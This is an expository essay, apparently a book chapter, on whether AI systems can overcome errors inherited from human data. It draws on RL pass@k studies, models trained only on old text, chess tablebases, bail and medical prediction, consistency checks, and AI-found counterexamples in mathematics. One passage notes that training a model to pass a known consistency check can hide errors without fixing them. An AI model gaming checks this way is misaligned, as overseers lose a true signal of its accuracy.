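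Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that trained models did better than their base models on a single try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. In one training run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries fell.

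Training can raise a model's average accuracy on one try while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many tries. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 10% of tries, and training raises one success rate to 60% and lowers the other to zero. Average accuracy on one try rises from 10% to 30%, but with 256 tries the base model will almost certainly solve both problems and the trained model only one.

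Correct answers reached by bad reasoning could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. Other work they cite found that base models also recheck their steps, a behavior that had seemed to emerge in R1-Zero.

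Two of their other results bear on the role of human data. A KL penalty, which helped AlphaStar, left single-try accuracy about the same here but made pass@128 much lower. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's. The model therefore learned to solve new problems through imitation but not through rewards, which counts against the expectation that training on rewards is how a model escapes human blind spots.

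Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their findings. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports mixed evidence. In one experiment, a small model got 29 GSM8K problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, but the base model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. In another, 2,000 more steps after training had apparently levelled off raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even with scoring that was lenient about formatting. The paper calls this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

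*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) provides the clearest sign of new solutions, using an artificial task. On the task's harder problems, solutions that follow the ordinary rules tend to exceed the 256-token limit. The base model almost never found a complete solution, even with 1,024 tries, but after reinforcement learning it reliably found one within 16. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts improved it faster at first but then stalled, while reinforcement learning kept improving it.

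On ordinary mathematics problems, a model may learn to solve new problems even while its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 tries, falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some became solvable after the base model had failed on all 256 tries. A larger number went the other way, so the total fell. However, a model that is right once in 1,000 tries has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the same base model would have solved some of the problems listed as unsolvable if given another 256 tries. A count of new solutions has to subtract those.

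The same arithmetic weakens a claim in *KARL* (2026), about an agent trained to search for information over many steps. After three rounds of training, the agent's best result in two tries beat the base model's best in 16, which the paper takes as evidence of new capabilities. But if the base model solves a problem on 1% of tries and the trained model on 60%, the base model has a 15% chance of solving it within 16 tries, and the trained model has an 84% chance within two. Training could therefore produce such a gap just by raising the probability of solutions the base model could already find.

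The evidence for the opposite claim is also weak in places. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states without qualification that reinforcement learning enables a model to solve essentially no problems that the base model couldn't. In its test of a 14-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. That fall would amount to one problem on a 30-problem test, a common size in this research.

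The work of 2026 makes the strong version of the 2025 claim hard to defend. Reinforcement learning often just makes existing solutions more likely, but with enough steps and suitably hard problems it seems able to add new ones. None of these experiments tested human blind spots, because people or a program had already worked out the answers to their problems. AI-found counterexamples to conjectures that mathematicians believed are more relevant, although they don't show which stage of training made the difference.

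### Removing a belief from the training text

A direct test would need paired training runs. A developer would choose one false belief, remove every text that asserts it from one copy of the pretraining data, and remove an equal amount of unrelated text from the other. Both models would then get identical reinforcement learning. Suppose that before this stage the false belief appears in 60% of the unfiltered model's answers and 10% of the filtered model's, so the texts asserting it account for 50 percentage points. If the rates afterwards are 15% and 10%, reinforcement learning has removed nearly all of the inherited error, whereas rates of 55% and 10% would mean that most of it has survived.

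If the rewarded problems included the belief itself, the test would show whether a direct correction works. Leaving the belief out would show whether better reasoning in mathematics spreads to mistaken beliefs elsewhere. That is more useful to know about blind spots, because nobody can write a correction for an error nobody has noticed. The filtering would be hard to get right, because a crude filter would also delete articles that repeat a myth to debunk it and would miss texts that only imply it.

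Training text can also be filtered by date. A model trained only on text written before an error was corrected can't have learned the correction from that text. Telling a modern model to answer as if it had an earlier cutoff is not a substitute because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, this doesn't reliably remove what the model learned about later events.

Several groups have now trained such models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained one of the largest, Talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. Talkie did worse than its twin on average. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on knowledge questions, and the two did similarly on basic language and numeracy. This is close to a paired run, but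 the models differ in all of their training text rather than in one belief, so the comparison can't show where any particular error came from.

Talkie can also write a little Python, a programming language invented some 60 years after its cutoff. Given examples and 100 tries per problem, it produced a few correct programs, all one-liners or small changes to the examples. In one case, it was given a function that shifts each letter forward by five places and wrote the inverse by changing a plus sign to a minus. That shows some ability to go beyond its sources, but it is little evidence that Talkie can reject a belief found in all of them.

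Modern text keeps leaking into Talkie's training data, because old books have modern introductions and catalogues give wrong dates. An earlier, smaller version correctly identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and Levine and colleagues report that the current one can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Later training adds more modern influence, because they used a current AI model to judge Talkie's answers, and after that training the smaller version answered in listicles.

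Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter. They built the example answers for their model, TypewriterLM, from documents published before the cutoff, allowing only words from the source passage and a short list of function words. The model predicts descriptions of events after 1913 less well than descriptions of earlier ones, as it should, while a modern model predicts both about equally well. But the restriction to old text also limits the model's ability. Trained on 54 billion tokens, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% on the harder part of a school science test, where guessing would give about 25%. If a model this weak fails to overturn the science of its day, the reason could be that it can do little science.

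Smaller models seem to stay within the ideas of their sources. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained one on texts from 1800 to 1875, and it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung".

The closest thing to a test of whether a model can escape errors in its human training text comes from physics. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Hla described the photoelectric effect to it, in which light knocks electrons out of metal in a way that 19th-century physics could not explain. One of its answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, though, and tended to imitate the phrasing of old texts without connecting the phenomena.

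Imitation alone may not explain this failure, because a related model was also trained with reinforcement learning. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a pre-1900 model rewarded for reasoning about observations that its physics cannot explain, and reports a score of 0.58 on a physics test. The score is hard to interpret because telling a model that an observation contradicts its physics gives away part of the discovery, and whoever judges the explanations has to know which one was eventually accepted. A cleaner experiment would reward the model only for predicting measurements, such as how fast electrons leave a metal under light of different colors, and then check whether its explanations changed too.

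## Telling a better decision from one that is only different

Someone grading Machina Mirabilis can compare its ideas about light with those physicists later accepted. Nobody can do that for a mistake people still make, so a tester who suspects one needs a standard other than expert opinion. An exact solution is the best standard, but few problems have one. Far more problems have records of how past decisions turned out, though these often lack the results a tester needs. Without either, a tester can still check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other.

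### Exact answers in chess endgames

Computers have solved every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings, though not chess as a whole. They worked backward from finished games to build endgame tablebases, which list the result of each position if both sides play perfectly.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a six-piece tablebase to study human mistakes. They counted a move as a blunder only if it worsened the result the player could still force, for example by turning a win into a draw. A strong chess program would have been less reliable for this, because it may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compared players with an engine of about their own strength and found that when a player's move differed from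 the engine's, the player's could be better.

Anderson and colleagues used about 200 million amateur games from an internet chess server and a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They extracted 24.6 million amateur moves and 880,000 top-level moves from positions where the player was not already losing.

The position turned out to matter more than the player. If a position has n legal moves and b of them are blunders, its "blunder potential" β is b/n, the chance that a random move is a blunder. Now suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder. The chance of a blunder is then

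γ = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

This curve fitted the data well, with c at about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. When half of the legal moves are blunders, it gives a blunder rate of 6% for amateurs and 1% for top players. When nine tenths are blunders, the rates are about 38% and 8%. The gap reflects time pressure as well as skill, because the amateurs had three minutes each for the whole game.

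Anderson and colleagues found that chess players rated 2,700 blundered more often when 90% of the available moves were blunders than players rated 1,200 did when 30% were. They also trained a program to pick out the blunders from a set of moves in which half were blunders. It was right 73% of the time when given the number of safe moves and blunders available in the position, 75% when also given these counts for the opponent's possible replies, and 55% when given only the players' ratings.

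Most of these blunders are not blind spots, because a vote among strong players would usually find a safe move. By the formula, most amateurs blunder only when a position has more than 15 blunders for every safe move, and most top players only when it has more than 100, a ratio that positions with so few pieces hardly ever reach. But the curve is an average, and in several of the most common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples that Anderson and colleagues show, the player had a forced win and could not lose, so there was nothing to gain by giving up the win. Perhaps players pick up a rule of thumb as they improve, and it fails in these positions. If so, these positions would be a good place to look for errors that a program could inherit.

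People are only moderately good at guessing where others go wrong. In an online quiz, 720 chess players saw pairs of positions and had to pick the one where the player had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program.

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) ran a similar test on Leela Chess Zero, which learns by self-play. They chose a set of three- and four-piece endings and tested every position in which a wrong move could change the result. They used an early network, which had trained only briefly from random play, and the strongest one available in May 2021. Each network played both without search and with a search of 400 simulations. The table combines the results for their six four-piece endings, which have 20.6 million positions in all.

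| Version of Leela | Mistakes | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Early network, no search | 2,061,880 | 10.0% |
| Early network with search | 171,936 | 0.83% |
| Strong network, no search | 47,581 | 0.23% |
| Strong network with search | 714 | 0.003% |

On three-piece positions, the strong network with search made no mistakes. It still falls slightly short of perfect play, which Kong and colleagues define as choosing an optimal move in every legal position. In one remaining error, the program chose a king move that threw away a win, and it needed about 12,000 simulations to switch to a different move. Without search, the network erred more often at distances from checkmate that few positions share, probably because it had seen few examples in training. It had also never learned from human games, so these errors look like its own.

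Without search, a chess engine's network can make errors that no competent player would make. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared Leela with Stockfish, a leading engine of a different design, on endings with up to five pieces. Without search, Leela's network made mistakes in 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, and Stockfish's in 1.47% and 1.67%. When it had a queen and a rook against a single pawn, Stockfish's network erred in only 0.26% of the winning positions, but in 87% of those errors it could have captured the pawn, a chance that people rarely miss.

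### Putting people and engines on the same positions

These studies measured human and machine mistakes separately, but a tester could measure both on the same positions. The tester would take positions from human games, record the most common move among strong players and the engine's move, and look up both in a tablebase. This would show which positions the players, the engine or both got wrong.

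The main difficulty is that good engines make few mistakes. Anderson and colleagues used 320,000 common positions for their main prediction test. At the error rates in the table, Leela's strong network would get about 740 of them wrong without search but only about 11 with it, which is too few for a useful comparison, so the tester would have to study the network without search.

Suppose most strong players blunder in 2% of the positions, or 6,400. If human and machine errors were unrelated, they would coincide in about 15 positions. Sixty shared errors would be four times the expected number. Kappa would be a poor summary here because it could not exceed about 0.2 with error rates this far apart.

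Some positions are hard for any player, so the tester should compare positions with similar blunder potential. The tester could also compare Leela with a second network of the same design that trained on human games before self-play. Errors that the second network shared with people but Leela did not make would probably be inherited.

Such an experiment would cover only a small part of chess. Endings with few pieces depend heavily on calculation, whereas a blind spot like the one about early 3-3 invasions in Go concerns a move's value a hundred or more moves before the end. A tablebase also treats all moves that keep the same result as equal. Two moves may both lead to a draw with perfect play, but one may give a human opponent many more chances to go wrong. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports a related pattern from online games, in which positions selected because engines rate them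 as equal produced lopsided results between people.

### Outcomes in place of expert labels

Most real decisions have no tablebase, but many have consequences that someone can record. One example is osteoarthritis of the knee, in which the joint gradually breaks down. Radiologists grade its severity from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the scale might miss something inside it. Asking more radiologists would not settle which explanation is right, because they would all use the same scale.

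American researchers trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score, on a scale from 0 to 100, from the X-ray. They used 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients for training and 11,320 from 1,295 other patients for testing. They then calculated how much of the difference in pain between groups remained among patients with equally severe disease, measuring severity first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's prediction.

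| Difference in pain score | Black and other patients | Lower and higher income | Without and with a college degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any adjustment | 10.6 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| At equal severity by radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| At equal severity by the network | 6.1 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, and the network's prediction accounted for 43%. Much of the pain that seemed to come from outside the knee was therefore visible in the X-ray. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, so it had not just learned to recognise a patient's race.

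During training, the network also had to reproduce the radiologists' grades and 18 other features that they record, which the researchers hoped would steer it toward medically meaningful patterns. These labels did not confine it to the radiologists' view, since its main target was the patients' pain. But a system trained on outcomes can still miss patterns that are missing from its data. When the researchers left all Black patients out of the training data, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial difference as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for equally large training sets that included them.

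The radiologists may have graded damage to the bone accurately, even though their grades were a poor guide to pain. The network was not a very good guide either, as it explained 16% of the variation in pain scores, against 10% for the grade. The researchers could not tell which features of the knee it relied on, so radiologists can't yet check its reasoning or learn from it. Replacing the grade with the network's score would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%. Nobody knows whether those patients would benefit, because no surgeon had used the score to choose them.

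### When a decision hides its own outcome

Every patient in the knee study reported a pain score, whatever grade the radiologist gave. In many other fields, an outcome exists only if somebody made a particular decision. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a lender who wants to know if a program could choose borrowers better than loan officers. The lender can look up whether a borrower repaid a loan that an officer approved and the program would have refused, but there is no repayment record for a loan that the officer refused and the program would have approved. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

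In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) found a partial solution to this problem using data from New York City's courts. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on the records of released defendants to predict that risk, using a working sample of 554,689 cases. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the program put in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then missed a court date.

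That alone does not prove the judges made a mistake. They may have known the risk and accepted it because jail does great harm to the people in it. To separate poor prediction from a high tolerance for risk, the researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones.

The researchers first checked that the judges had seen similar defendants. Within one courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week, which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working, and defendants' recorded characteristics did not vary with the judge's leniency. They then sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group's release rate was 6.6 percentage points lower.

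Next, they took the people released by the most lenient judges, for whom the records show who came back to court. The program jailed some of them on paper, riskiest first, until its release rate matched that of the second group. Because the program never released anyone the judges had jailed, the calculation didn't require a guess about how those people would have behaved.

Finally, they compared the program's choices with those of the second group. These stricter judges had jailed an extra 6.6% of all defendants, which reduced missed appearances by 9.9%. The program would have reduced them by 20.1% if it had jailed the same number of people, and it could have matched the judges' 9.9% by jailing only an extra 2.8%. All of the program's additional detainees would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, compared with only a third of the judges'. A stricter judge who ranked defendants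 as the program did would have jailed the riskiest of them first, so a difference in tolerance for risk cannot explain the pattern.

The comparison could still make the program look better than it is if lenient judges are unusually good at using information missing from the records, such as a gang tattoo. The people they release would then be safer than their records indicate, and their good behaviour would be wrongly credited to the program. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on people released by the lenient judges and using it to forecast the behaviour of people released by stricter ones. The forecasts were about right, whereas they would have been too optimistic if the lenient judges had been exceptionally good at screening.

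Some of the judges' errors came from individual inconsistency. A model trained to imitate their decisions did better than they did, much as chess networks can beat the players they imitate by not copying their occasional blunders. Other errors were systematic. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports the economist Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour. Neither finding shows that most judges share the same mistake.

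The method is poorly suited to finding such a mistake because it relies on some judges having released people whom others would have jailed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that when a case looks so clear that every expert makes the decision that prevents an outcome, cases like it never enter the data. If all judges wrongly jail a certain kind of defendant, no record will show that these people would have come back to court. The opposite mistake is easier to catch, because the records will show the missed court dates if all judges release a kind of defendant who rarely comes back. Go players' neglect of early 3-3 invasions was a similar mistake of shared caution. AlphaGo could expose it by playing the move, but a court would have to release people whom every judge considers too risky.

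Estimates of what a program could achieve by deciding every case itself therefore rest on assumptions. The journal version of the bail study, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), estimates that the program could reduce crime (here, missed court dates in New York) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The researchers assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. They also tested a worst case, in which everyone whom the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to miss court if released, and the estimated reduction in crime was still about 58% as large.

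Researchers who don't want to make such assumptions can calculate a range instead. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing human decisions with those of a program that has never been in use. In its simplest form, the range of possible differences in average cost has the width

(1 + ℓ) · Pr(D = 1, A = 0)

In the loan example, Pr(D = 1, A = 0) is the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the program would approve. The cost of approving a bad borrower is set at 1, and ℓ is the cost of refusing a good one. If 10% of applicants fall into this group and both mistakes cost the same, the range is 0.2 wide. The data might then show only that the program costs between 0.15 less and 0.05 more per applicant than the officers, so either could be better. The range has zero width if the program approves no one whom the officers refused, but such a program could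 not reveal that the officers had been too cautious. A randomised trial of two ways of working, such as officers with and without a program's advice, can narrow the range because each may approve people whom the other refuses.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only partial answers when the human decision-maker saw information that the program lacks. An exact answer requires assuming that hidden information plays no part and that every kind of case had some chance of producing an outcome. A blind spot that leads every expert to refuse the same cases violates the second assumption.

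Even complete outcome data can mislead if it leaves out something people care about. A judge might release someone who is likely to miss a court date but jail someone who might commit a violent crime. Kleinberg and colleagues found that deciding whom to release by their risk of missing court would also have reduced arrests for new crimes by 11.1%, so the two goals did not conflict there. Each application needs this check, because a program can easily beat experts on one measure by neglecting the others.

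### Consistency without an answer key

When a tester has neither a solution nor a record of outcomes, some pairs of answers can still be impossible to reconcile. If a model puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%, it can't sensibly put the chance of the team surviving the group stage at 40%. Nobody needs to know how good the team is to see that at least one number is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test. A model f is consistent if, for all inputs x₁, x₂ and so on,

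P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

P is a relation between questions, and Q is a relation that must then hold between their true answers. For example, P might be "the second chess position is the mirror image of the first" and Q "the two evaluations are equal". One violation proves that the model is wrong about at least one of the questions, but doesn't show which one.

Fluri and colleagues applied four such checks to Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

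| Change that should not affect the evaluation | Positions tested | Differed by more than 0.25 | Differed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

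The failures were rare but sometimes serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only about three- to sixfold. A program designed to look for failures found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. Similarly, researchers found KataGo's worst weakness only when they looked for it.

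Consistency checks are also useful for forecasts, because the true answer does not exist yet. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for the probability of an event and of its opposite, which should add up to 1. The sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases. Rewording a question changed the forecast by more than 0.2 in 12.5% of cases. The model did worst on Bayes' rule, P(A|B) · P(B) = P(B|A) · P(A), which it strongly violated in 58.8% of cases. Today's models are far more capable, so these rates are weak evidence about them.

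A model can improve on one check without becoming more consistent in general. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, strong inconsistencies between the two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But violations from rewording rose to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule rose to 68.6%. A developer who trains a model to pass a known check may therefore lose a useful warning sign without getting better forecasts.

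Legal experts often disagree about the right decision but can still agree that some pairs of decisions make no sense. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether to grant bail. They then made each record better or worse, for example by changing the number of earlier crimes, and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse version. The low rate may only reflect the simplicity of the task, since a model that follows a crude rule about a few numbers will usually be consistent, and one that denies everyone bail always will be.

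Paleka and Sudhir (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, proposed measuring inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader could sell the model two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the Democrats win and one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, for a profit of at least 20 cents. Models that did better on these measures also tended to have better Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome. Consistency can therefore hint at which forecaster is more accurate before the outcomes are known, but it can't test for an error that all the forecasters may have learned.

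If a false human belief obeys the same rule Q as the truth, a model that copies the belief exactly will pass every test based on Q. For example, a model can give a 90% chance that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and a 10% chance that it is not, which is consistent but badly wrong. Testers also choose rules that people find obvious, and people's settled beliefs are likely to obey many of those rules. Passing a consistency check is therefore weak evidence that a model is right, and even weaker evidence that it has escaped a human blind spot.

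Failing a check proves an error but does not show where it came from. Leela's conflicting evaluations of a rotated board are almost certainly its own errors, since it learned without human games and a beginner can see that the positions are equivalent. When a language model changes its answer because the wording changed, the source of the error is harder to identify, because people do that too.

Tablebases could be used to measure how many errors such checks miss. The boards that Fluri and colleagues rotated had at least eight pieces, and existing tablebases stop at seven. A tester could repeat the experiment with seven or fewer pieces and look up the correct result for every position. If Leela misjudged 1,000 positions and only 200 of them also failed the rotation check, the check would have missed 80% of the errors. Testers would then have a measured miss rate for chess, though it might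 not apply to forecasting or law.

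## Mathematics: proofs against what experts believed

A mathematical proof establishes which answer is right, even if most experts expected the opposite, whereas a consistency check may reveal only that there is an error. In 2026, AI systems proved several results that contradicted what most specialists believed. These results are the best evidence so far that a model trained on human text can escape a mistake that most of its sources share.

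Human readers can all overlook the same gap in a proof. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle reduce that risk because they accept a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions and earlier results. People still have to check that the theorem entered into the computer is the one they meant, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Proof assistants also can't show whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, because they only check finished arguments. A shared belief can mislead mathematicians when they make that choice.

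### Pairs of points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by picking a distance that occurs more often in the grid and rescaling the grid so that this distance becomes 1. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so a point deep inside a grid has 16 others at distance √65, compared with four at distance 1. The number 65 is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by another such prime, 17, doubles the number of neighbors to 32. It also increases the distance, so the grid must be larger for most points to have all their neighbors inside it.

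Balancing the two effects gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero very slowly as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero. The best proven upper bound is n^(4/3), from 1984.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The company had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a simpler version, with their comments, as Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*.

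The new construction starts from the same grid, whose points correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and choosing between the two factors produces different points on the same circle. Erdős used more and more primes within the Gaussian integers, while OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and moved through a sequence of number fields of growing degree. A field's degree is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its numbers, which is two for the field that contains the Gaussian integers. In suitable fields of high degree, a single prime such as 101 splits into many factors and so offers many choices.

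In the simplified proof, the field has degree 2f and the prime splits into f pairs of factors. Using the factors in each pair up to k times gives (k + 1)^f combinations. Not every combination produces a usable number, but the loss is at most a factor of r^(2f), where r depends on the fields. The count U of usable numbers at distance exactly 1 from zero therefore satisfies

U ≥ ((k + 1) / r²)^f

In many sequences of fields, r grows too and can cancel the gain. Number theorists already knew how to build infinite sequences, called infinite class field towers, in which r stays below a fixed limit. If k is large enough, the gain then outweighs the effect of r at every degree.

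The number of points and the number of unit distances then both grow exponentially with f. If there are n = A^f points and B^f unit distances, with B larger than A, the number of unit distances is n^(log B / log A). With A = 100 and B = 110, the exponent would be about 1.02 however large n became. Erdős had conjectured that the exponent could not stay above 1 by a fixed amount as n grew.

The real improvement is much smaller. In the version Alon and colleagues work out explicitly, the exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and Will Sawin, one of the nine, later raised the excess to 0.014. Nobody could have noticed such a gain by drawing points. If C is 0.7, the exponent for Erdős's grid stays above 1.014 until log log n reaches 50, when n has more than 10²¹ digits.

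### Why specialists missed it

Mathematicians made this mistake about a well-studied problem. Noga Alon thinks every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. But Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, believes most of them were trying to prove the conjecture. Erdős had offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof, but he always said he expected the conjecture to be true, and for decades nobody found a better example than his. Mathematicians had also proved that the conjecture holds, in a certain sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane.

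Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had thought about the problem a little and never considered disproving the unit distance conjecture. He had been persuaded of it by its connection to another Erdős problem, about how few different distances n points can have. If a set of points has few different distances, some distance must occur many times, so the conjecture would imply a lower limit on the number of different distances. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had proved nearly that limit, and Gowers took their success as a sign that the unit distance conjecture would follow, although a false conjecture can also have true consequences.

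According to Bloom, a mathematician had to meet four conditions to succeed: spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove it, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to see that suitable fields exist. If one specialist in ten met each condition, and the conditions were unrelated, only one in 10,000 would meet all four.

Even someone who thought to try number fields had good reason to give up. Sawin explains that the natural next step is to replace the Gaussian integers with a single other field and then add more primes, as Erdős did. The number of useful primes up to a size X is then about X / (2 log X) whatever the field, so every field gives Erdős's bound. The bound improves only when the degree of the field grows without limit while the primes stay small. As with aircraft in the StarCraft example, the first step toward the better strategy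 brings no reward.

Jacob Tsimerman came close when, at a colleague's suggestion, he looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but found that frightening because such attempts take a long time and often fail. He suspects AI systems have an advantage here because they can keep working on unpromising approaches without getting overwhelmed.

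Other comments in the same paper make the model's proof seem closer to human work. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that experts like the paper's contributors would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one together for about as long as they spent studying the model's proof. She adds that without that proof, nobody had a particular reason to assemble them. Arul Shankar calls the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious. Gowers imagines giving an expert a short list of hints: look for a counterexample, generalize the known construction, then try fields of increasing degree with small primes. He suspects that the expert would need few further hints, and far fewer than for Guth and Katz's proof.

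Nobody can test Wood's claim now, because the experts know the answer, but later events support it. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Bloom, Sawin and others used similar techniques to settle another Erdős problem, the sum-product conjecture. Bloom had thought about that problem before and said that people try a bit harder once they know something might be possible. Mathematicians seem to have lacked a reason to search in that direction more than the ability to do so.

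The model seems to have looked for a counterexample on its own. Shankar reports that most of its chain of thought, the working it writes before an answer, went into building one. OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of that working, so outsiders can't measure the share precisely. The wording of the task also matters, since a request to "prove or disprove" a statement already includes part of Gowers's first hint.

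### A counterexample that fits on one line

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, points near enough to each other never land in the same place, so the map is reversible close to every point. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a map with a constant, nonzero determinant can always be reversed as a whole by another polynomial map.

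In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a map in three dimensions for which the answer is no. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Two points are enough to show that the map is not reversible. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term with an x or a y vanishes, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The coordinates are then

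F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The map sends both points, and also (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). The determinant takes longer to check. Near the origin, the map is approximately (z, y, 2x), which has determinant −2. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, used Isabelle to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere.

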